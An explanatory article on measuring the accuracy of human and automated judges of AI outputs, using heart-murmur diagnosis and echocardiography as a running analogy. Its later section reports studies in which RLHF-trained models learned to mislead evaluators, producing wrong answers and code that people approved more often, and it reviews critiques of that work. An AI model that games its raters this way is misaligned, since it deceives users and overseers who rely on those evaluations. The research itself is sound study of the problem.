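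Evaluators can easily check too few of the cases that look safe. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) examines one system in which people gave a positive verdict to only 77% of the outputs in the highest-scoring group. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows that Neyman's rule rarely selects cases the judge is confident about, and can need far more labels when those cases might turn out much worse than predicted. The paper's own method chooses cases partly by how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction. In the example above, an evaluator who trusted the judge and assumed that only 0.1% of the 8,100 programs were faulty would check 123 of them instead of 238. At the true rate of 2.2%, those checks would find about three faults, so one more or one fewer would again change the estimate considerably.

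## When the check is imperfect or does not exist

An echocardiogram is a good check on a murmur, but the people who take and read it make mistakes. They also have to decide how bad a leak must be before it counts as disease. Many AI outputs have no check as good as an echocardiogram.

### Where the scan goes wrong

Kadle and Phoon list 11 patients in whom Phoon's ear was right or the scan was misleading. Ten of them had a hole between the ventricles. In one child, earlier scans had missed a tiny hole that remained after surgery, and Phoon's examination led doctors to it. In eight others, the ultrasound beam met the jet of blood at a poor angle. Ultrasound detects only the part of the blood's speed along the beam, and the pressure gradient depends on the square of the speed. A beam 30 degrees off the jet gives 87% of the true speed but only 75% of the true gradient.

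An error like this can suggest a second disease. The pressure in the right ventricle is roughly the patient's systolic blood pressure minus the gradient across the hole. One four-year-old had a systolic pressure of 104 mmHg and a measured gradient of 61, which implies 43 in the right ventricle, a sign of high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Phoon had estimated a gradient of 73, which implies a nearly normal 31. In four similar patients, a leak in another valve allowed a separate estimate of the lung pressure, which was normal.

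Kadle and Phoon chose these examples from 1,193 patients, so the list can't show how often the scan is wrong.

Doctors also disagree when they read the same scans. *The Echocardiographic Diagnosis of Rheumatic Heart Disease* (Marangou, Rwebembera et al., 2024) reviews studies of the standard criteria for recognising valve damage caused by rheumatic fever. In one, fifteen cardiologists classified the same 200 echocardiograms as showing no disease, borderline disease or definite disease. Their kappa was 0.65 for definite disease and 0.49 for the three-way choice. This version of kappa assumes chance spreads verdicts evenly, so two cardiologists agreed about 82% of the time on definite disease and 66% of the time on the three-way choice. They were all reading stored images, and a second technician scanning the same patients would probably have added more disagreement.

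Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can measure the volume of blood that leaks back, often grades a leak differently from echo. In *Comparison of mitral regurgitation severity assessments*, the two methods gave the same grade in 31 of 53 patients with an abnormally thick heart muscle. Of the eight leaks that were severe on echo, only two were severe on MRI. In *A comparison of the severity of tricuspid valve regurgitation*, which covers 115 adults born with heart defects, 19 of 23 leaks that were moderate on echo were mild by MRI volume. MRI isn't a perfect check either, since its two ways of grading those leaks agreed with a kappa of only 0.48.

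These patients had unusual hearts, and the Tromsø participants may have been easier to grade. But the Tromsø researchers set the threshold for significant regurgitation between mild and moderate, where echo and MRI disagreed most in the second study.

Even with a perfect measurement, someone would still have to choose the threshold for disease. The share of innocent murmurs in Tromsø fell from 45.8% to 26.9% when mild regurgitation counted as disease. Waaler and colleagues also scored their murmur-detecting program against three definitions of significant disease, using the same recordings and scans.

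| What counted as significant disease | AUC |
|---|---|
| Any stenosis, or regurgitation that is at least moderate | 0.60 |
| Any stenosis, or severe regurgitation | 0.73 |
| Any stenosis, or regurgitation that is at least moderate and comes with breathlessness | 0.86 |

The program's measured performance rises from poor to good as the definition of a case changes, even though the program stays the same. Much of the gain comes from leaving out quiet valve leaks. The program detects stenosis very well, and people with stenosis make up about an eighth of the cases under the first definition and about two-thirds under the last.

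### What a flawed check does to a rater's score

Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty. A test suite catches 90 of them but also fails 45 of the 900 sound ones. A perfect rater fails exactly the 100 faulty programs. Measured against the suite, that rater catches only 90 of 135 failures, a sensitivity of 67%. Another rater who makes the same mistakes as the suite scores 100%, so choosing between the two by score would favor the worse rater.

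Errors in the check therefore make a rater look less accurate if the rater's own errors are unrelated to them, but can make the rater look more accurate if the rater makes the same errors. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* warns that ignoring errors in the standard can make a new test seem less accurate than it is, and can make the estimated prevalence too high or too low. In the example above, the prevalence estimated from the suite is 13.5% instead of 10%.

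The table below examines whether errors in the echocardiogram could explain why the Tromsø listeners missed so much disease. Nobody knows the echocardiogram's true error rates in that survey, so the table uses assumed rates, the same for people with and without a murmur. The Rogan–Gladen formula is applied separately to each group in Davidsen and colleagues' data.

| Assumed sensitivity and specificity of the echo | People who truly had disease | Listeners' sensitivity | Listeners' specificity |
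|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 392 | 35.5% | 79.4% |
| 90% and 95% | 339 | 40% | 80% |
| 90% and 90% | 230 | 49% | 80% |

In the last row, nearly half of the 392 echo diagnoses are false, and the listeners still miss about half of the real disease. Scan errors could explain some of the misses, but probably not most.

The accuracy of this correction depends on its assumptions. *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, a review of methods, considers it useful when researchers have reliable information about how imperfect the standard is and how strongly its errors correlate with the test's.

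### Which AI outputs can be checked

The murmur routine needs something to confirm the verdict. AI outputs vary widely in what they offer, as these examples from earlier sections show.

| Available check | Example | Does "judge, then confirm" transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | Assertions in Python programs (2026) | Yes, for every case and straight away |
| Expert check | Olympiad-style proofs marked by former contestants (2025) | Yes, on a sample, with some errors in the check |
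| Later outcome | Astronomy questions compared with later papers (2026) | Partly; feedback is slow, and someone has to decide whether the outcome occurred |
| Consensus label only | AI-written comments on research papers, judged by pairs of scientists (2026) | Only the blind judging; raters can learn to agree, but nobody can confirm that they are right |
| No single right answer | Scenic routes offered by a metro kiosk against its instructions (2026) | Only after the developer decides what matters most |

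Mechanical checks, such as test suites, answer keys and programs that verify formal proofs, come closest to the echo. They are often cheaper and more consistent, but they can still be incomplete. A test suite finds only the faults that its tests trigger, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof without establishing that the formal statement means what its author intended.

Expert checks suit the routine almost as well if the evaluator samples carefully. Later outcomes suit it less well, and are better for scoring raters than for teaching them, because a rater who learns after two years that a research question was a good one has probably forgotten why it looked unpromising. The astronomy study also relied on people to decide whether a later paper had answered the question, and those people often disagreed.

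Doctors, too, sometimes have only a label that experts agreed on. *Use of expert panels to define the reference standard in diagnostic research* (2013) reviewed 81 studies in which at least two people settled the final diagnosis from several test results. More than a third of the studies were in psychiatry, and about a fifth were in cardiovascular medicine. In 83% of the studies, the published report omitted at least one critical detail of how the panel worked. A reader can't tell, for example, whether panel members voted independently or followed the most senior person.

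Many outputs need more than one kind of check. In a legal answer, software can confirm that a cited clause exists, a lawyer can decide whether the clause supports the claim, and different clients may want different amounts of detail. A single overall score mixes all three, so an evaluator calibrating raters should collect separate verdicts and confirm them where possible.

### A known answer to a narrower question

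Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, studied automated judges that check whether a model's answer is faithful to a set of source passages. For each of 300 questions, they used models to change one fact in the passages. For example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in 2024 became 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

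GPT-5.4 also labelled each answer in a separate step, in which it was told of the change. The label recorded only whether the answer had adopted the false fact. Because a model assigned it, the label was not a mechanical check, but it was as narrow as a test for one known fault. The judges had the broader task of flagging any factual error.

The judges raised 209 flags in 1,087 verdicts on answers that avoided the planted fact, a false alarm rate of 19% when scored against the label. One person then reviewed 25 of those flags and confirmed none as a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. For example, Grok correctly flagged an answer about the US Securities and Exchange Commission that avoided the planted claim but credited the agency with changes to lease accounting that the passages attributed to another body.

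Most of the 209 flags were on answers that gave no conclusion or reported conflicting evidence. Those answers avoid the planted fact, but they can still be wrong if the original passages clearly answer the question.

Even with no genuine false alarms in a sample of 25, the true share could be as high as about 12%. The sample was also spread across types of answer, not drawn at random, and a single reviewer applied a strict reading of the passages. Still, the review avoided the mistake of re-examining only disagreements, because the same person also checked 54 verdicts on which the judge and the label agreed, and upheld 52.

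The narrow label also makes another of the study's results hard to interpret. Among answers that avoided the planted fact, judges flagged those from their own model 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two judges did. Scored against the label, the lower rate looks like greater accuracy, but if nearly all the flags are right, it could mean the judges overlooked more real errors in their own model's answers. Selvam and Ghosh don't interpret the difference as leniency, partly because the judges caught the planted errors about equally often whichever model wrote the answer.

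A test suite can mislead in the same way. If the suite tests only whether a program sorts records correctly, a rater who fails the program for exposing customers' passwords will be counted as raising a false alarm. An evaluator should read some of these apparent false alarms before treating them as mistakes.

### Planting errors

Planted errors give an evaluator known answers where none existed. Selvam and Ghosh put false facts in the sources rather than editing the answers, so the errors appeared in ordinary, fluent prose. A sentence altered by hand may stand out for reasons unrelated to its truth. The judges in the study caught 85% of the answers that repeated the false fact outright, which is a direct measure of sensitivity.

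Planting an error well takes some care. Of the 300 alterations, 25 failed at least one of the study's quality checks. One changed "two" to "seventeen" in a claim about a cryptocurrency's 19 upgrades, but this didn't change the answer to the question. Even when the alterations were sound, only about half of the answers stated the false fact outright. Some models refused to answer, and others left the fact out.

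Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose an evaluator hides 20 errors in a batch, and raters find 16 of them along with 40 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the raters have found about 80% of both, so the batch contained about 50 real errors and about ten remain. If the real errors are subtler, more than ten remain.

False alarms are a harder problem, because an output without a planted error isn't necessarily sound. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with the criteria for rheumatic heart disease, which had become the standard and so couldn't be tested against anything else. Their partial solution was to apply the criteria in populations where the disease is so rare that almost every diagnosis had to be false. According to Marangou and colleagues, three such studies found no definite cases but classified 0.5% to 0.8%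 of people as having borderline disease, some of which may have been false alarms. An evaluator of AI outputs could similarly include solutions that several experts have already checked line by line.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) used planted cases at both extremes. Its dataset, UPHELD, consists mostly of conversations written by professional scriptwriters. At each point in a conversation, a model proposed the next reply, and five people compared it with the writer's own reply on content and style and said whether it was reasonable. The researchers mixed random replies and paraphrases of the writer's reply in with the models' replies. The raters scored the random replies lowest and the paraphrases highest. This is good evidence that they were paying attention, but it is a weak test of whether they could tell a good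 reply from a slightly better one.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement patterns

Statisticians have also tried to estimate accuracy without any known answers. In a latent-class model, every case belongs to a hidden group, such as "faulty" or "sound", and each rater has an unknown sensitivity and specificity. Statisticians look for the values that best explain the pattern of verdicts. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for several observers who rate the same cases. Hui and Walter published one in 1980 for two tests used in two populations with different prevalence.

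Estimating raters' error rates without a perfect check requires at least as many independent numbers from the data as there are unknowns. Three raters who answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The unknowns are also seven, namely each rater's sensitivity and specificity, plus the prevalence. Two raters give only three numbers for five unknowns. Adding a second population, as Hui and Walter did, gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided that the tests' error rates are the same in both populations. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* gives a similar "Rule of Three" for repeated readings with a single test, which need at least three readings per person.

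The estimates come from who agrees with whom. If two raters make independent errors, the share of cases that both flag exceeds chance by π(1 − π) × J_A × J_B, where π is the prevalence and each J is a rater's Youden's J. Let c_AB stand for that excess. With three raters,

π(1 − π) × J_A² = c_AB × c_AC / c_BC

so a rater who agrees with both colleagues more than they agree with each other comes out as the most accurate. The frequency with which all three flag the same case then helps to separate prevalence from accuracy. A related method, described in *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory*, estimates each rater's competence from the pooled answers and gives the better raters more weight. The study applied it to readings of elbow X-rays.

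All of this assumes that the raters' errors are independent once the true group is known. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives exact formulas for three tests and concludes that these formulas "clearly have no basis" if that assumption fails.

The Tromsø data show how badly it can fail. In a hypothetical example, three listeners each report 90% of the audible murmurs and wrongly report a murmur in 3% of the people without one. There are 487 people with an audible murmur, and 139 of them have valve disease, as in the survey.

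| | What the model would estimate | Listeners' true accuracy for valve disease |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 23% | 19% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 34% |
| Specificity | 97% | 79% |

The model finds whatever hidden property best explains the agreement, which here is an audible murmur. It has no information connecting that property to a valve. It also has as many unknowns as there are independent numbers in the data, so it fits them perfectly and a poor fit can't reveal the mistake. The imagined listeners are plausible, since any two of them would have a kappa of 0.76, close to the 0.717 of the real listeners.

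Raters of AI outputs who all trust a proof because it is polished would agree with each other even if the proof were wrong. Repeated votes from one model would have the same problem because they share the model's blind spots, even though they satisfy the rule of three.

Defenders of the method reply that it is sometimes reasonable to assume independent errors. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared ways of reading a genetic variant and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. Different laboratory procedures may well go wrong for different reasons. The paper acknowledges that positively correlated errors would make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. With more than three tests, researchers can add correlations to the model and see whether it fits better.

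However, estimates from models that allow for correlated errors change with the kind of correlation researchers assume, and the data can hardly ever show which assumption is right, according to a summary of *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) from NIH, the US medical research agency. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found in simulations that estimates could be severely biased with few tests and a couple of hundred cases, especially when the disease was rare. Different versions of the model could agree and still be wrong.

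Researchers in both lines of work recommend getting the true answers for some cases. Albert and Dodd later found that confirming even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed correlations. An evaluator with 1,000 graded outputs and a budget for a few dozen expert checks should therefore do the checks first, then fit a latent-class model that also uses the other ratings.

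### When to keep a disagreement

In the cases discussed so far, disagreement between raters was mostly a sign of error, but for some questions it may be information worth keeping. If three of five raters find a chatbot's reply reasonable and two don't, a majority vote records the reply as reasonable and discards the evidence that many users might dislike it.

UPHELD has many such cases. The average kappa between its raters was 0.33, and all five gave the same rating only about a quarter of the time. Subasic and colleagues grouped the replies by how much the raters agreed, then measured how well automated judges matched the most common human rating.

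| Agreement among the five raters | Judge using a 1–5 scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two gave the winning rating | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four did | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five did | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The judges did best where people agreed. Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of a case's difficulty, and suggest using it to develop better automatic measures. Where people disagree, an evaluator could send the case to an expert, or avoid penalising a judge heavily for siding with the minority.

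But the same pattern could arise if every case were equally difficult. Suppose five people each independently answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. A three-to-two majority is right in 70% of cases and a unanimous verdict in nearly 99%. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case would match the three-to-two majorities 62% of the time and the unanimous verdicts 79% of the time. At least some of the rise in the table probably reflects more accurate labels rather than easier cases.

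Some individual ratings in UPHELD also look like mistakes. In a tutoring conversation, a student asks how much money Janet has after starting with five dollars, spending three and getting $1.50 back. The writer's reply gives the answer, $3.50, and offers to explain it. The model's reply works through the steps and reaches the same answer. One rater said the two had "very little overlap of content". Raters did have instructions to mark down a longer reply, to 3 at most on the five-point scale, but this rater gave it a 2.

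Another problem with comparing every reply to one writer's version is that a conversation can continue in many good ways. Subasic and colleagues tried to show that their conversations leave little room for this by having GPT-4o write two replies at the same point and then judge whether the content was similar. It judged them similar in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. But the replies may be similar because the same model wrote both, so replies from two different writers would have been a better test.

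The study's pilot runs reduced some of the noise. Raters struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers asked only whether a reply was reasonable. They also cut the style scale from five levels to three after participants found five confusing.

An evaluator can separate error from real differences of opinion by giving raters the same case again some weeks later. A rater who changes their verdict was probably unsure or careless, while a disagreement between raters that persists may reflect different standards or values. Showing raters the evidence is a stronger test. Most of the programmers who accepted a faulty assertion would presumably change their minds after seeing it fail. But the people who gave the metro kiosk credit for a scenic route could reread the rule against it and still think the passenger got good service.

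## When the cases change, or are shaped by the ratings

A rater's sensitivity and specificity depend partly on the cases, so values measured carefully on one batch can be wrong for the next, even if the rater listens or reads exactly as before.

A change in prevalence alone affects only the predictive values. But if patients have milder disease than before, a doctor catches a smaller share of them. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect, a change in sensitivity or specificity caused by a change in the mix of easy and hard cases. It can also occur among healthy people, since a group with many innocent murmurs produces more false alarms.

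### Leaks with and without symptoms

Waaler and colleagues, who trained a murmur-detecting program in Tromsø, first counted everyone with a moderate or severe leak as a case, then only those who were also breathless at rest or during everyday walking.

| Leak | AUC, all cases | AUC, cases with symptoms | Sensitivity, all cases | Sensitivity, cases with symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic regurgitation | 0.63 | 0.76 | 55% | 82% (14 of 17) |
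| Mitral regurgitation | 0.55 | 0.71 | 56% | 69% (18 of 26) |

The published percentages imply that the program flagged only about half of the aortic leaks without symptoms, but also flagged 35% of people with no significant aortic leak. The figures for people with symptoms are rough because, with 17 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 57% to 96%. The leak may not have caused the breathlessness. Some participants had more than one faulty valve, and a narrowed aortic valve could explain both the symptoms and the murmur.

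Hospital patients are more likely to have symptoms, so studies that recruit them tend to make a test look better. Waaler and colleagues compare their Tromsø program with a similar one that Chorba and colleagues described in 2021. The two detected murmurs about equally well, with AUCs of 0.969 and 0.958, but for mitral regurgitation Chorba's program had an AUC of 0.865 and the Tromsø program 0.549. Chorba's team had tested 29 patients with the disease against 62 healthy controls. This comparison probably makes both groups easier to classify, because the sick have more audible leaks and the healthy have fewer innocent murmurs and mild faults than people in a general population.

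An algorithm's sensitivity can depend on how severe the cases are. In cross-validation, the algorithm developed by McDonald and colleagues caught 90% of severe mitral leaks but only 50% of moderate ones. Their study had one severe leak for every three moderate ones, which gives an overall sensitivity of 60%. If only one leak in 20 were severe and the rest moderate, sensitivity would be 52%.

McDonald and colleagues expect their algorithm to do worse in real screening, where both prevalence and severity are lower. Their reported sensitivity of 72% and specificity of 82% come from a study in which 45% of patients had significant disease. At that prevalence, 77% of the people flagged would have it. At Tromsø's prevalence of 19%, the figure would be 48%, and if milder disease also cut sensitivity to 50%, the figure would fall to 39%. An evaluator can calculate the drop from 77% to 48% in advance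 from the new prevalence alone, but would need to know how well the algorithm detects mild cases to predict the further drop to 39%.

### The same murmur in different people

Spectrum effects also occur within a single study. In Tromsø, the chance that a murmur meant valve disease ranged from 10% in younger women with no previous heart attack to 67% in older men who had had one. In Davidsen and colleagues' statistical model, being male multiplied the odds of disease by 3.3, being 70 or over by 2.0 and a previous heart attack by 2.3. Together these multiply the odds by about 15, which raises a 10% chance to 63%, close to the published 67%.

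Differences in prevalence explain only part of this. In the whole sample, a man's odds of valve disease were about 1.4 times a woman's. Hearing a murmur multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). If the listeners' error rates were the same for both sexes, this factor would be too, and the ratio of men's odds to women's would have stayed at about 1.4 among people with a murmur. It was 3.3, so a murmur seems to have been more than twice as strong a sign of disease in men as in women. The comparison is approximate because the 3.3 is adjusted for age and other factors and the 1.4 is not, but it fits the finding that women had more murmurs and less disease.

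The 67% is uncertain too. Only 41 people with a murmur, across both sexes and all ages, reported a previous heart attack, and the model explained less than 20% of the variation in who had disease. A doctor could reasonably use these figures to decide whom to scan first, but not to rule out disease in a younger woman with a murmur.

The reliability of a flag on an AI output can also depend on the kind of output. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one automated judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. It misjudged 2.3% of the items for a film catalogue, 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. The people who labelled the items could see the judge's verdict, so the true error rates may be higher. An average over the three catalogues would overstate the judge's error rate for films and understate it for Amazon.

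### A new model with fewer and subtler faults

Developers usually want to know whether a new model is better than the last one. Suppose a rater catches 90% of obvious faults and 40% of subtle ones, and wrongly fails 10% of sound answers. The new model gives half as many faulty answers as the old one, and most of its faults are subtle.

| In 1,000 answers | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
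| Obvious faults | 160 | 30 |
| Subtle faults | 40 | 70 |
| Faults the rater catches | 160 | 55 |
| Sound answers the rater fails | 80 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 55% |

The rater fails 24% of the earlier model's answers and 14.5% of the new one's. If the evaluator corrects the new figure with the Rogan–Gladen formula but uses the sensitivity measured on the earlier model, the estimated fault rate is 6.4% instead of the true 10%. The evaluator would report that faults had dropped by two-thirds when they had only halved.

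People who rely on the rater gain even less, because an approved answer is as likely to be faulty as before. The rater passed 760 answers from the earlier model, of which 40 (5.3%) were faulty, and 855 from the new one, of which 45 (5.3%) were faulty.

These numbers are invented, but *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models are worse at noticing a missing premise in a chain of reasoning than a contradiction or a fabrication. With a generic prompt, the models caught 31% of the missing premises. With a prompt that listed the types of error, they caught 79%. The false alarm rate on sound reasoning was 20% with both prompts. So when a new model makes different errors, updated instructions may restore some of the lost sensitivity.

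Newer models can also be harder to judge. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested three generations of models as detectors of machine-written text. The newest detectors were the best overall, but their miss rate rose to 13.4% on text from the newest generation. This is only indirect evidence about graders, because spotting machine writing differs from spotting mistakes.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tests the simpler case where only the share of correct answers changes. About 51% of the answers under test were correct, but the researchers varied the share in the checked sample. The Rogan–Gladen estimate had an average bias below 0.7 percentage points. A method that translates the judge's scores directly into expected quality was 14 points too low when 30% of the checked answers were correct, and 14 points too high when 70% were. Reusing error rates is therefore safe when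 only prevalence changes, though the estimates may still be imprecise.

### Borrowing another model's error rates

Fiedler's May 2026 paper tests what happens when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another's. Reusing the rates halves the labelling needed to compare two models, but it assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it.

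Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Automated judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions as the checked sample and the rest for the comparison. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last two columns use the same total number of labels.

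| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Corrected with each model's own checks (PPI++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In biology, the correction turned a small lead for Gemma into an apparent 33-point lead for Qwen, and the 95% interval excluded zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave a 22-point lead for Qwen.

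The algebra explains why the correction makes matters worse. When both models share one set of error rates, most of the formula cancels and leaves

corrected lead = raw lead / J

where J is the judge's Youden's J, measured on Qwen's answers. In biology it was 0.38, so the correction multiplied the raw lead by about 2.6. Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so if the raw verdicts favour the wrong model, a shared correction will only make the mistake look larger.

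The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model because Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J on Gemma's answers was 0.09, barely better than guessing. The cause doesn't seem to be judges favouring their own model family, since the Gemma judge also accepted only 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, against 98% of Qwen's. Some of these rejections may not have been mistakes. A model can pick the right letter after poor reasoning, and a judge that rejects the answer for its reasoning is then counted as wrong.

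Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. That difference would have been a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where its interval included zero even though the shared correction produced a false lead. When two models are nearly equal, even a small difference in how the judge treats them can determine which one appears better.

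Checking each model separately was the best approach overall, but it still overstated Gemma's lead in biology by ten points. The judge was so inaccurate there that the estimate depended mostly on the checked questions, and Gemma probably happened to do well on those. A good raw comparison doesn't prove that the judge is accurate, either. In law, Mistral Large rated 72% of Gemma's answers correct when only 33% were, but it overrated Qwen's by a similar amount, so the errors cancelled and the raw lead was almost exactly right.

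Fiedler studied automated judges, but the same algebra applies to human raters. A rater who finds one model's style clearer could accept more of that model's correct answers, or more of its wrong ones.

### Models trained on approval

Developers often train models to produce the kind of output that raters approve, so if raters overlook certain faults, the training can favour those faults. Murmur grading doesn't have this problem, because a leaking valve doesn't become quieter when doctors listen for it.

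Suppose half of a model's faulty answers have obvious faults, which raters catch 80% of the time, and half have subtle ones, which they catch 30% of the time. The raters' overall sensitivity is 55%. Because they miss more of the subtle faults, 78% of the faulty answers they approve have subtle ones. If the next version's faulty answers resemble the approved ones, the raters' sensitivity falls to 41%, and another round lowers it to 34%. The raters are as good as before at catching each kind of fault, but their approvals have made the subtle kind more common.

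Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a model with a reward model. The researchers used two small models from 2023. One chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

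For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for those. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

They then took 250 questions per task and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. No evaluator knew which version had produced an output or saw the same question twice. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

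| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong outputs using only questions that both versions had got wrong, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the rise. Careless judging doesn't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes on them.

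The later programs had fewer of the errors that people look for first, and their structure was harder to follow. In one example, a program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but passed all four that the evaluator had written. The evaluator was certain that the program was correct.

The question task gave evaluators three minutes, too little time for most people to read the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With more time, they might have caught more of the false arguments.

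### What later work disputed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious problems with the question task. The training software had cut stories to about a tenth of their average length, so 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. The trained model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly.

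They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

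Wen's team replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that cutting long texts is common in popular training software. They had also withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't mention it, and readers could easily take the results as typical of ordinary training.

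The critique is weaker for programs. The software had cut about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they don't dispute the general risk.

They also didn't repeat the human study. Its measurements still show that people accepted more wrong outputs after this training, but not how large the effect would be if the model and the reward had enough information. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives partial support, though it didn't measure how often raters were wrong. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, a rise of 48%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common.

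### Training on the scan instead of the murmur

Developers of heart-sound programs also have to choose what to train them on. Waaler and colleagues trained their program on the listeners' murmur grades because too few people in the survey had valve disease to train it on the scan results. There were 1,244 recordings in which at least one listener had heard a murmur, but only 45 people in the development set had aortic stenosis. They acknowledge that the program couldn't learn anything about disease that the grades didn't reflect, such as a change in the loudness of the normal heart sounds.

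McDonald and colleagues trained their program on echo results instead. They argue that a program trained to copy cardiologists is unlikely to outperform them, and won't learn to use sounds that people can't hear or don't recognise as a sign of disease. Murmur labels also vary between listeners. A program that looks for murmurs would rule out disease with high confidence in people whose disease causes no murmur, so its probabilities would likely be badly calibrated.

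To get enough cases, the researchers recruited heavily from hospitals, and 793 of their 1,767 patients had significant valve disease. The algorithm relied partly on human labels, because it learned to detect murmurs from public recordings before the researchers retrained it on echo results.

McDonald and colleagues' algorithm had an AUC of 0.83, against 0.60 for Waaler and colleagues' Tromsø program under a similar definition of disease, but the choice of labels may not explain the gap. The Tromsø program reached 0.86 when leaks counted only if the person was breathless, and McDonald and colleagues' patients were much more likely to have symptoms or severe disease. Their definition also included the valves on the right side of the heart. Comparisons with other programs are also harder because some studies discarded poor recordings. One rejected 21% of its recordings, while McDonald and colleagues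 kept all of theirs. A fairer test would train the same program on both kinds of label and try both versions on the same patients.

A program trained on scans can also learn to use clues that have little to do with the valves. In McDonald and colleagues' study, 19% of the patients with significant disease had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, compared with 3% of the others. Irregular beats are audible, so the algorithm may have learned to treat them as a sign of valve disease. Hospitals recruited 87% of the patients with disease and only 32% of those without, so differences in background noise could also have helped. Such clues might improve the AUC in this study but be much less useful in a general practice.

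### What each kind of training misses

Training an AI model on human preferences is like training it on murmur grades. Raters can reward qualities that no test measures, such as a clear explanation or a suitable tone, but they can't penalise a fault they don't notice. Training on checkable outcomes is like training on scans. A test suite can penalise a fault that every rater would miss, but only if one of its tests triggers it.

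Wen and colleagues also trained the same kinds of model with checkable rewards, given for choosing the correct answer or for passing every test in the benchmark. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the questions. The models became more correct, and people accepted wrong outputs much less often than after the original training. For the story questions, though, the reward didn't depend on the quality of the argument. The explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they weren't sure.

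A reward that can be checked automatically can still be a poor one. The original reward for programs automatically checked whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Training on it made wrong programs more convincing and barely improved correctness, while training on all the tests, an average of 34 per problem, did improve it. A preference-based reward can work well when the judge has enough information. Chandna and colleagues raised accuracy to 72% with a reward model trained on human preferences, after letting the model see the story.

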